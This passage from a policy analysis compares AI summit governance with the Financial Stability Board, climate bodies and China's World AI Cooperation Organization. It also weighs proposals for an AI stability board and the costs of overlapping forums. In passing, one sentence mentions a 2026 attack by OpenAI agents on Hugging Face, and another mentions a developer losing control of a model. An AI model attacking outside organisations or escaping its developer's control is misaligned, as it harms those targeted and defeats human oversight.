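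In the letter, Bailey also warned that many countries have no systems for managing how developers release advanced AI, and he asked governments to support safe release "on a global basis" as a priority. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). This concern is close to the original subject of the AI summits, and it comes from a central banker whom finance ministers take seriously.

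The FSB itself can do little about that part of the problem. It promised only to look at steps "within its mandate and expertise", and its members supervise banks, not AI developers. They can require a bank to test its backups or have a second supplier, but they generally cannot tell an AI company to delay a model. The finance ministers could pass the request to colleagues who deal with technology, and the Geneva summit would be an obvious place for those colleagues to discuss it.

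### Proposals for an AI stability board

The idea of copying the FSB for technology is older than the AI summits. Robert Fay, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019, mainly to coordinate rules for online platforms. *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, proposed the best-known version for AI. It was written by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. In their "Geotechnology Stability Board", national regulators and standard-setting bodies would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading.

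Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted the board to work directly with the largest AI companies, which they compared to banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. That makes sense, since the companies know the most about their models, but it would give the companies a larger role than banks have in the FSB. Banks can comment on the FSB's drafts but have no seats in its plenary. Suleyman's own company would have been among those affected.

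An AI board on this model could have a more suitable membership than the G20. The FSB includes countries that matter in finance even if they are not in the G20, and an AI board could likewise include Switzerland and the UAE, the next two summit hosts. The board could also start small, since even the FSB's budget is only about 15 million francs, two and a half times what Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva.

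The main difficulty is that most governments have no AI regulator to send to an AI board. The FSB works because its members can change the rules for banks in their own countries, while the AI safety institutes mostly test and advise. Without agencies that have regulatory powers, an AI board would produce recommendations that its members could not carry out. The EU has such powers under its AI Act, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no single agency that licenses advanced models as bank regulators license banks.

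The board would also have few standards to adopt at first, because AI has no agreed measure comparable to bank capital. By the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee had been writing bank standards for decades, and supervisors already agreed on roughly what capital was and how to measure it.

Governments have also not been through an AI disaster that they all want to avoid repeating. The incidents of 2026, including the OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, worried regulators but cost governments far less than the bank rescues. Supporters of a board can reasonably answer that its purpose is to act before such a disaster, and that the Financial Stability Forum already existed when the 2008 crisis came. The Forum did not prevent that crisis, but because it existed, the leaders were able to enlarge it within months.

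Finally, the United States would oppose a new board, and if it joined, it could block decisions because they would require consensus. Proponents might get further by asking existing financial, aviation or energy regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, as the FSB has done in finance. But that would leave out risks that belong to no single sector, such as a developer losing control of a model.

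## Climate: small groups of large emitters beside a universal treaty

International work on climate change began with a treaty open to every country, which governments agreed on in 1992, whereas the FSB is limited to the main financial centres. From 2005 the largest emitters also met in smaller groups, partly because the universal talks were achieving little. In its early years, one of these groups, the Clean Energy Ministerial, resembled the AI summits, and it later acquired a secretariat.

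### The convention, its conferences and its scientists

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992. They promised to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. Every country eventually signed, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. A permanent secretariat in Bonn prepares the yearly Conference of the Parties (COP), where the members negotiate. They have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus or something close to it.

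The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) called the protocol's practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic". Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country pledges a new target of its own every five years, and the members periodically review their combined progress.

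The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, is separate from the convention and four years older. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. Volunteer scientists write its reports, and governments approve the main summaries by consensus. The IPCC also does technical work for the convention, for example on how countries should report their emissions.

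Keeping the scientists outside the negotiations protects their work when the negotiators disagree. Politics still has some influence, because governments have to accept the summaries. In *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, Victor (2016) drew on experience as an IPCC author to argue that approval by consensus encourages vague language.

COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ran longer than any earlier COP. Türkiye and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an overall pact, but the EU, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Members adopted many smaller decisions. Outside the formal talks, where they did not need everyone's consent, around 80 countries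 set a target of getting 35% of their final energy use from electricity by 2035, a joint pledge similar to the gift baskets at the nuclear summits.

### Gleneagles, the Major Economies Forum and the G20

In July 2005 Britain made climate change a main subject of the G8 summit at Gleneagles, Scotland (the G7 was called the G8 while Russia was a member). The leaders of Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa attended as guests. Ministers from about 20 countries continued the discussion until 2008 but did not agree on any emissions limits. The summit's main contribution was to bring together large emitters that the Kyoto Protocol had put in different categories. Keohane and Victor thought the G8 could easily add climate change to its agenda because the group already existed and was always looking for things to discuss.

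The United States set up two groups under President George W. Bush. The six members of the Asia-Pacific Partnership, including China and India, were supposed to develop cleaner technology together. The partnership achieved little, partly because some of Bush's officials opposed any effort to limit warming, so the promised benefits did not seem credible. In September 2007 Bush invited a larger group to Washington. Mignone's *International Cooperation in a Post-Kyoto World* gives the reason for such meetings, which is that a climate treaty depends on the actions of "perhaps 20 or fewer" nations.

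President Obama relaunched the larger group in 2009 as the Major Economies Forum, with 17 members. At L'Aquila in Italy that July, its leaders recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C. They could not agree to halve global emissions by 2050, a goal the G8 countries had supported. The 2°C figure reappeared five months later in the Copenhagen Accord, which a group of leaders drafted at the end of the UN conference. The accord also contained a promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020.

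Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and a few others objected to the accord's content and how it came about, so the conference only "took note" of it instead of adopting it as a decision. But countries later used it to submit their own emission pledges, an early version of the method they adopted in Paris.

Victor attributes some of the success in Paris to smaller groups that were already working on forests, soot and methane. The French hosts also had several fallback plans and worked closely with the convention's secretariat, which the Danish hosts in Copenhagen had not managed to do. A summit host therefore gains little from an experienced secretariat unless the two cooperate.

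The Major Economies Forum had no staff of its own and depended on American interest. The first Trump administration let it lapse, and President Biden revived it in 2021. In the meantime, Canada, China and the EU had started a similar series of ministers' meetings. They were still hosting these meetings in June 2026, when China's environment minister told colleagues in Brussels that cooperation had to continue without the United States (Euronews' *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026)).

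The G20 chose a narrower subject. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, its leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term. Subsidies encourage people to burn more fuel, so ending them should reduce emissions, and it should also save governments money. Keohane and Victor point out that the G20 was well placed to agree on this because it involved finance officials, but that energy was only one of 17 agenda items and the leaders made little progress on emissions in general.

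The promise had no deadline, and each government could decide which of its subsidies were inefficient. Peer review was voluntary. A government that chose it described its own subsidies, and officials from other countries and the OECD commented. Only six members had completed a review ten years after Pittsburgh: China and the United States in 2016, Germany and Mexico in 2017, and Indonesia and Italy in 2019. Members of the FSB, by contrast, must undergo peer review.

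Subsidies have not fallen steadily since then. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly wealthy energy-importing countries, estimated the world's subsidies for fossil fuel consumption at $312 billion in 2009 and more than $1 trillion in 2022. The comparison is somewhat unfair because fuel prices were very high in 2022 and many governments were protecting households from them, but the promise did not stop them from doing so. The G20's interests have also changed. In September 2026 the United States hosted the group's energy ministers at an "Energy Abundance Ministerial" (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances U.S. Energy Priorities at G20 Energy Abundance Ministerial*, 2026).

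### The Clean Energy Ministerial

The most lasting product of the Major Economies Forum is probably the Clean Energy Ministerial, a yearly meeting of energy ministers. In July 2009 the forum agreed on a partnership to develop low-carbon technology. Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, announced at the Copenhagen conference that his country would host the first ministerial, according to IISD's *Summary report, 1–2 June 2016* (2016). It took place in Washington in July 2010, followed by meetings in Abu Dhabi, London, New Delhi, Seoul and Mérida. The US energy department did the staff work between meetings.

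By 2015 the ministers wanted a firmer structure. They set up a steering committee, then agreed on a framework document in San Francisco in June 2016. The document mostly formalised what the members were already doing, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission Decision on the endorsement on behalf of the European Union* (2016). It is not legally binding, but Australia still abstained because it had an election coming up, and Russia asked for a few more days. The American chair announced a general consensus, subject to confirmation by a few countries.

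The ministers also chose the IEA to host a new secretariat. This suited the IEA, whose members had recently asked it to do more on clean technology and to work more closely with large emerging economies (IEA). Eight of the 23 countries then in the ministerial, including Brazil, China and India, are still not full members of the IEA. China nevertheless offered staff and prepared to contribute $600,000. Several European countries, Canada, Japan and the United States also promised money, and Mexico promised to send an official. The arrangement resembles the OECD's role in the Global Partnership on AI.

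The move may have taken some time. The IEA expected to establish the secretariat in 2016, but the IEA's *Clean Energy Ministerial* gives 2018 as the year it began hosting. According to the Clean Energy Ministerial (2024), the team is still small and serves both the yearly meeting and all the work programmes.

Any member can propose a programme, and the others join only if they want to. In San Francisco, the United States, Canada, China, India and Saudi Arabia joined a campaign for more efficient cooling. Brazil had doubts about another campaign, which encouraged companies to buy renewable power, but the other members could start without Brazil. The ministerial now has 29 members and 20 such programmes. The IEA coordinates six of them, including those on electric vehicles and hydrogen. Countries can also take part without becoming members. The Clean Energy Ministerial (2022) listed 18 that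 did, including Switzerland, Kenya and Ghana.

It is difficult to say how much all this has reduced emissions. The campaigns set targets such as distributing ten billion efficient light bulbs or certifying 50,001 energy management systems by 2020, but countries had their own reasons to pursue these goals. India's lighting programme, which its delegates described as the world's largest, was a national policy. The ministerial's advice centre had existed for several years when a UN official called it "a gem yet to be discovered and used widely enough". In 2016 the members accounted for about 80% of global carbon emissions, by IISD's figure, but none of them was required to cut emissions.

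The Clean Energy Ministerial has worked well as an organisation, though. In August 2025 South Korea hosted the ministerial's sixteenth meeting, in Busan, in the same week as a meeting of Asia-Pacific energy ministers (Clean Energy Ministerial, 2025). Germany and the IEA will co-host the 2027 meeting in Paris (IEA, 2026). The ministerial kept its rotating hosts and voluntary commitments when it acquired permanent staff, so an AI summit could also add permanent staff without a treaty.

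### Victor's case for fewer countries

The American political scientist David Victor made the best-known argument for small groups in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006). He began with the "law of the least ambitious program", an idea from the Norwegian scholar Arild Underdal. If every country has to agree, the result can be no more ambitious than the least willing country will accept. The law has exceptions, for example where an organisation can decide by majority vote. Victor concluded that only the most important countries should take part in key climate agreements, and that those agreements should give them strong reasons not to back out.

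*Roles for a G20 in Addressing the Threats of Climate Change?* (Victor, 2004) reports that the ten largest emitters produced 58% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2001. The largest twenty produced 74%, and the next twenty added only 16%. Victor wanted leaders to start with the countries willing to pay for cuts and the large emitters that would act only if someone else paid. He thought oil exporters were likely to obstruct an agreement, and he described low-lying island states as "terrified bystanders", with good reason to worry but no influence over the problem. The leaders of the main emitters would find workable solutions and then offer them to all other countries, so the UN climate convention would continue.

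As well as small groups of countries, Victor proposed more use of non-binding promises, high-level conferences and regular reviews, citing cooperation to clean up the North Sea as an example. Because the goals there were not binding, governments were willing to set ones they might miss. Regular conferences and reviews then helped turn these goals into practical plans, and governments had to explain themselves when they fell short. The AI summits already use non-binding promises and high-level conferences, but they lack regular reviews.

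A later version of the proposal included a permanent body of professional reviewers, similar to the IMF's staff. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Victor Proposal* objected in its summary that voluntary pledges might not stop countries from relying on others to cut emissions.

By 2010 Victor and Robert Keohane were describing climate governance as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. They expected it to last because governments' interests differed too much for one comprehensive system, and they thought its flexibility could be an advantage when nobody knew which policies would work. They also identified the main trade-off in using an existing forum, which is that organisers don't have to set up a new one but must accept its members and their existing expectations.

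### The reply from the countries left out

Countries outside the small groups object that they have the most to lose. An island state may produce almost no emissions and still disappear under the sea, so it has little reason to let the largest emitters decide how much warming is acceptable. Tuvalu made this objection in Copenhagen, where its delegate compared the offer of money to thirty pieces of silver.

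The temperature goal is the clearest case of wider membership changing the result. The 17 major economies had settled on 2°C. In Paris, island states and their allies persuaded governments to aim for well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Victor considered 1.5°C "ridiculous" and believed the coalition behind it was held together by little more than slogans. Victor's judgement of what was achievable has held up well so far. A UN report in October 2026 projected more warming than before, partly because of American policy (AP's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026)). But even if the goal is hard to reach, the agreement would have understated the danger to the island states if they had not taken part.

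The record since 2006 supports Victor's case for non-binding pledges more than his case for small groups. The Paris Agreement let countries make their own non-binding pledges, much as Victor had recommended, but nearly 200 countries took part. The Major Economies Forum had only 17 members and still failed to agree on halving emissions, because the most difficult disagreements were among those 17. The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty on the ozone layer that every country has joined, also fits his argument poorly. Some studies found that it had reduced warming gases far more than Kyoto did, since many chemicals that damage the ozone layer also warm the planet.

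### The American withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the convention and the IPCC (White House, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). No country had previously announced that it would quit the convention. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February (Schonhardt, *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*, 2026), a month after completing its exit from the Paris Agreement. Most of the details below come from Carbon Brief.

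| | Framework convention | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| How a country leaves | Written notice, which takes effect after a year | No formal procedure; it simply stops taking part |
| American position | Still a member until 27 February 2027 | Missed the plenary meetings of March and October 2025 |
| Usual American share of funding | About 22% of the core budget | About 30% of all voluntary contributions since the IPCC began |
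| Who is filling the gap | Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists | Charities and universities, which help American authors to attend |
| What the United States can still do | Attend talks as an observer | Return at any time as a UN member |

The American exit from the climate convention has little immediate effect because the United States had already stopped paying, reporting its emissions and attending meetings. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who studies the negotiations, expected the convention to survive, though an American exit ten years earlier would have seriously threatened it. The IPCC is continuing with its next reports, and 55 of their authors work at American institutions. If the US government stays away, it will have no say over the reports' wording. Funding is a bigger worry for the IPCC, which relies on voluntary contributions and warned in October 2025 that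 they were falling at an increasing rate.

Experts disagreed about how American absence would affect the negotiations. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, expected better results without Trump's negotiators. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, thought agreement might become harder, because the United States had often brokered compromises. The failure in Antalya fits Biniaz's view better, although the EU and the vulnerable countries might have rejected the pact anyway.

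A government can also obstruct a forum from outside. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the International Maritime Organization delayed the plan.

Rejoining the climate treaties may take the United States longer than leaving them. A future president could rejoin the convention 90 days after submitting the papers, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that, but lawyers disagree on whether the Senate would have to approve the convention again by a two-thirds majority. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American governors and members of Congress in Antalya promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement. A country can return to the AI summit declarations without any legal procedure, as the United States did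 in New Delhi.

Work that needs American support is at risk in either type of forum. The Major Economies Forum stopped meeting when the United States, its convener, lost interest. The climate convention can continue without the United States because it has a treaty, a secretariat and almost every other country, but it did not produce a pact in Antalya. For an AI summit, the more practical precaution is to avoid depending on one government for money or staff. The International AI Safety Report still depends on Britain in this way.

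### Emissions and AI capabilities

Climate negotiators have fairly good figures for how much carbon dioxide each country emits from fuel, because anyone with detailed energy statistics can estimate them. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outsiders could currently "get pretty close" to the emissions figures the American government used to publish. Emissions from farming and land use, and of other gases, are harder to estimate, and even the estimates for American fuel depend on the government continuing to release its energy data.

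AI has no statistic comparable to a country's emissions, a bank's capital or kilograms of uranium. Test results depend on which tasks the testers choose and how much help they give the model. Governments can estimate a country's emissions from its coal and oil use, but they cannot estimate the abilities of an unreleased model from outside. AI pledges modelled on the Paris Agreement would therefore be harder to check.

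Climate change and AI also develop at different speeds. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so the damage depends mainly on the long-term trend rather than on any one year's emissions, as Victor explained in the 2004 memo. Negotiators who fail at one climate conference lose time but can try again at the next. AI capabilities can change within months, so a five-year cycle of pledges would be much too slow, and even a promise made at a yearly summit may cover abilities that newer models have already surpassed.

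A group chosen by Victor's arithmetic would be much smaller for AI than for climate. The United States and China alone accounted for nearly nine in ten of the notable models that the UN panel counted for 2025, whereas three-quarters of carbon emissions came from twenty countries. Nearly every other country would then be in the position of Victor's island states.

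## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases differ most in who does the work between leaders' meetings and in whether anyone checks the results. The table compares them as they stood at the end of 2026.

| Case | Members | Staff | Source of mandate | How promises were checked | Who was absent | What outlasted the leaders' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7: Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU | OECD | G7 leaders, 2023 | Companies report to the OECD, which verifies nothing | China; India is only a guest | The code and the yearly reports |
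| G20: AI work | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None of its own | Leaders' declarations and each year's presidency | A university group scores selected promises | Switzerland and the UAE; South Africa is barred in 2026 | The AI principles of 2019 |
| GPAI | 46 countries and the EU | OECD | Founding statement of 2020, then a joint partnership with the OECD | No outside check | China, the UAE and most of Africa | Its projects, now in the OECD's budget |
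| UN: Dialogue and panel | All 193 member states | UN staff | General Assembly, 2025 | No promises to check yet | Nobody, but the United States opposes both | Too early to say |
| Nuclear security | About 50 invited countries | Officials of the host and the guests | Leaders' communiqués | Governments reported at the next summit | Iran and North Korea; Russia in 2016 | The removal of uranium and a treaty amendment |
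| Finance: FSB | 24 countries and territories, and the EU | Fewer than 40, at the BIS | G20 leaders, 2009 | Compulsory peer review, with published results | Most developing countries | Bank rules in national law |
| Climate | Nearly every country in the treaty, 17 in the Major Economies Forum | A secretariat in Bonn; none for the Forum | A treaty of 1992; leaders' decisions | National reports and reviews under the treaty | Island states from the Forum; the United States is leaving the treaty | The treaty, the IPCC and the Clean Energy Ministerial |

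Most efforts that continued after leaders lost interest either had paid staff to carry them on or never needed renewing. The OECD went on collecting Hiroshima reports while G7 leaders discussed other things, and the uranium that governments had removed from research reactors stayed out. Work tended to fade if it needed a new decision every year and nobody was employed to ask for one. New national pledges on nuclear security largely stopped when the summits ended, and South Africa's AI for Africa Initiative dropped out of the G20's texts after a year.

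Legal form seems to have mattered less. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, yet its members face the strictest checks of any group in the table. The climate convention is a treaty, but the United States stopped paying and reporting before it gave notice of withdrawal.

Where no staff existed to check promises, outsiders sometimes did it. The Toronto researchers score the G20, and a civil society group tracked the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which summarises the group's tracker, six of the 16 firms had fully met the commitments by the February 2025 deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. A year later, several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American think tank. The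 public could see from the tracker which companies were late, but no government had to respond to it.

### What seven cases cannot prove

The table doesn't show that an AI summit with a secretariat and peer review would do as well as the FSB. Several cases had staff, but only finance combined them with compulsory peer review. Finance also had a recent crisis, an agreed measure of bank capital and regulators who could close a bank, so it is unclear how much the staff and reviews contributed. Governments are more willing to pay for staff on subjects they already take seriously, so the staff may be a result of that commitment rather than a cause of it.

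The four AI cases also overlap as evidence, because the OECD runs the G7's reporting, wrote the text behind the G20's principles and houses GPAI. If the OECD is unusually capable, three of the cases reflect that. The choice of cases also favours forums that lasted, because a forum that met twice and dissolved rarely leaves much of a record. The Major Economies Forum and Bush's Asia-Pacific Partnership are the only clear failures here, and both were included as part of a broader discussion of climate.

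Seven cases are too few to show that something usually works, but a single counterexample can disprove a claim that it always does. For example, a treaty was not enough to keep the United States in the climate convention, and a general promise of cooperation was not enough to keep nuclear security on leaders' agendas.

### Institutions that overlap without a hierarchy

The AI bodies in the table form a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in which none ranks above the rest, much like the one for climate. The term comes from a 2004 study by Kal Raustiala and David Victor of the rules on plant genetic resources, such as the genes of crop varieties. Agreements on farming, patents, trade and biodiversity all covered the same seeds.

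Raustiala and Victor made four predictions about such a complex. Negotiators always start with earlier texts that cover part of the subject. Governments take an issue to whichever forum suits them. When they can't settle an underlying dispute, they leave contradictions between agreements, sometimes deliberately. Countries resolve these contradictions, if at all, as they put the rules into practice.

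The AI case fits the first two expectations well. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, and IAPS observed that much of the New Delhi Declaration repeats language from earlier UN resolutions. The last two expectations are harder to test because most AI texts require so little that they can hardly contradict each other.

In their 2010 paper on climate, Robert Keohane and David Victor proposed six tests for judging when a regime complex does more good than a single institution: whether its parts fit together, somebody answers for results, the rules are clear, the arrangement can survive shocks, it matches the science, and it is fair. The AI complex does fairly well on the science, with two expert reports that largely agree. It does worst on clear rules, because no government can tell from these bodies' texts how much risk from an advanced model is too much.

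Choosing a forum for the result it is likely to give is called forum shopping. In a 2009 article, Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier distinguished it from two more ambitious tactics. A government can move a subject to another forum in the hope of changing the rules everywhere, or it can write a conflicting rule in one forum to weaken a rule in another. They also pointed out that overlap between forums makes it harder to tell what a country has agreed to, which makes lawyers and experienced diplomats more valuable, and large governments have more of both.

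American behaviour since 2025 looks like forum shopping, though the United States may have used the G20 simply because its turn to hold the presidency came in 2026. It voted against the UN's scientific panel, but obtained favourable texts on AI from the G20 and asked the FSB for voluntary advice to banks. China, by contrast, wanted the UN to lead on standards.

Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal, Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl studied the problem from the organisations' side. They describe "orchestration", in which a body with little power of its own enlists others to reach the people whose conduct it wants to change. The body cannot command these intermediaries, so it offers them money, information or political backing. One example is the OECD collecting reports from companies for the G7.

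Orchestration depends on intermediaries that already share roughly the same goals. In the nuclear handover, INTERPOL used its action plan because the plan matched what its staff hoped to do, whereas the IAEA kept quiet about the summits because some of its members resented them. One participant in the Brookings discussion of summer 2026 described the UN's most plausible role in AI as "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks (Tanner and colleagues). But some of the parties it would coordinate, above all the United States, don't accept the UN in that role.

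### What studies of AI governance have measured

Several researchers have applied these ideas to AI, mostly by mapping or comparing institutions. Lewin Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance*, published before the first AI summit, sorted actors and initiatives by who was driving them and whether they worked inside the existing international system. Schmitt found that AI governance was fragmented but starting to centre on the OECD. The later history of GPAI and the Hiroshima reports fits that finding.

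Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether AI needed one central organisation, drawing on the history of other international regimes rather than quantitative data. They argued that a central body would be more efficient and carry more political weight, but might be slow and brittle, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. They warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would be stuck with it.

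Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues reached a similar position in 2024 after examining the political obstacles to new institutions. They called the existing AI bodies a weak regime complex and thought strengthening it was the most realistic course. In the same year, Roxana Radu counted 28 initiatives, measured how firm each one was and found many declarations.

None of these studies measured whether overlap changed what any government or AI developer did. They describe the institutions well, but claims that overlap helps or harms AI safety still rest on analogy and individual cases.

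### What overlap costs

The most obvious burden is on officials' time. The calendar in Tanner and colleagues lists at least seven international meetings on AI and digital policy between 15 June and 25 July 2026: the G7 summit in Evian, a summit in Washington on AI supply chains, the UN Dialogue, AI for Good, a UN forum on the information society, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a series of meetings of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. South Korea had a place at nearly all of them. A ministry with three people working on AI could not have prepared properly for half, and governments with small ministries are often the ones that most want a say.

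Overlap also lets governments and companies make the same promise repeatedly and present it as new each time. For example, most of the good practices in the Seoul commitments were already in the G7's code. Repetition does little harm by itself and may even help establish a norm, but it makes a busy year of diplomacy look more productive than it was.

The third and more serious drawback is that when several texts cover a subject, a signatory can point to the weakest. Companies committed to much less on severe risk in New Delhi than in Seoul, and IAPS called this a retreat. The New Delhi text did not cancel the Seoul one, and a company can follow both, but a firm that signed only in New Delhi can truthfully say it has made commitments on frontier AI at a global summit.

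### What overlap is good for

A second forum can continue work on a subject when the first one drops it. The Paris summit ignored the Seoul ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds, but the OECD now asks companies about these thresholds in its questionnaire. In climate policy, Canada, China and the EU began their own ministers' meetings when the first Trump administration let the Major Economies Forum lapse.

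Moving a proposal to another forum has limits, because the same governments sit in most of them. The United States belongs to the G7, the G20 and GPAI, which all work by consensus, so moving a proposal between them doesn't remove an American objection. This fallback works best when a forum's members have lost interest or lack time, and less well when a powerful member is firmly opposed. The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel over American opposition, but it has little power over American companies.

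Overlap also leaves room to experiment. The G7 tried company reporting with a small group of organisations before anyone proposed it worldwide, and members of the Clean Energy Ministerial start programmes without waiting for the rest. Failed experiments on this scale do little damage. But someone has to identify which experiments worked, and no body in the AI complex has that job.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

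China proposed the newest member of the AI complex, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the country's international state broadcaster. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The proposal then seemed to lose momentum. IAPS noted that the vice minister who led China's delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 did not mention it.

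Five months later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General Guterres present (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网 (*多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). The total reached 38 by mid-August and was the same in November.

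WAICO probably does not yet exist in law. Its founding agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and a foreign ministry spokesperson said three days later that China was the first to do so (Xinhua). No second ratification seems to have followed by early December.

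The agreement sets up a Council of all members and a Secretariat in Shanghai, and limits the mandate to civilian AI. Members are to help each other build skills and capacity, match supply with demand, support open-source development, and coordinate their governance rules and technical standards. They pay yearly contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals. Any state can apply, and it does not have to meet conditions about values or human rights as it would to join GPAI.

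The Council first seeks a consensus. If it can't reach one, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 did and nobody abstained, 18 votes would be enough. (Magliveras's figure of 13 votes for the original 29 signatories should be 14 on the same assumptions.) Neither China nor any other member has a formal veto. But if only three countries ratified, two could run the organisation, and Magliveras warns that this would defeat the purpose of having one.

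### Rival or supplement?

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's 2014 article on "contested multilateralism" gives a useful test: a dissatisfied coalition challenges an existing institution when it moves its activity to another body, old or new, whose rules and practices conflict with the institution's or significantly change them. For example, Germany and other supporters of renewable power helped to found the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels and nuclear power.

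WAICO meets only part of this test. China and many of the other founders are dissatisfied with bodies run by rich countries, and they have created a new one. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees a wider shift in Chinese diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards to the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as part of a bid to set rules with the support of the Global South. But WAICO does not yet have any rules that could conflict with those of existing bodies.

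The organisation presents itself as a helper to the UN. Its agreement lists convergence with the UN's work on AI as one of its functions, and Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative China launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Chinese magazine Caixin instead saw it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Both views can be true. The UN gets more requests for training and capacity-building than it can fund, so it would probably welcome help there. On standards, a bloc of 38 countries could arrive at UN talks with an agreed position, which might speed up the talks or make compromise harder.

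WAICO's closest rival is GPAI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI aimed at developing countries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among WAICO's founders, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed later. GPAI has one African member after six years. Some of the experts Brookings convened dismissed WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" with few African participants, but they were wrong about the participants.

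The experts had better grounds for their views on what China has contributed in practice. China's most specific offer so far is 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year for all developing countries. The experts thought China had done more to build other countries' AI abilities by releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, than by making diplomatic promises.

WAICO matters to the AI summits mainly as a competitor for attention. Its stated purposes include promoting safe AI and addressing risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson emphasized practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which is much closer to New Delhi's agenda than to Bletchley's. South Africa signed the WAICO agreement but did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, so at least one large country may find the Chinese body more attractive. China still takes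 part in the summits, and nothing in the agreement prevents other members from doing the same.

The United States may try to make countries choose between rival AI groups. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported plans for a letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June. The draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It named neither China nor WAICO, and the State Department had not sent it as of mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The choice would be awkward for Kazakhstan, which belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains (*US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026)). If governments had to choose, the system of overlapping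 forums would keep its drawbacks but lose its main benefit, because a country could no longer turn to a second forum when the first one failed it.

### Harmless and harmful overlap

Two bodies can work on the same subject without interfering with each other if they do different jobs. The Clean Energy Ministerial and the UN climate convention both deal with emissions, and most large economies have belonged to both. The convention's members negotiate national targets, while the ministerial's members run programmes on efficient cooling or electric vehicles. Joining a cooling programme does not weaken a country's target and may make it easier to meet.

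Overlap does harm when bodies give the same job to the same people and their texts conflict. The closest example is the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. Only the Seoul text requires a threshold set in advance, so a company that has adopted both can satisfy the OECD while breaking its Seoul promise.

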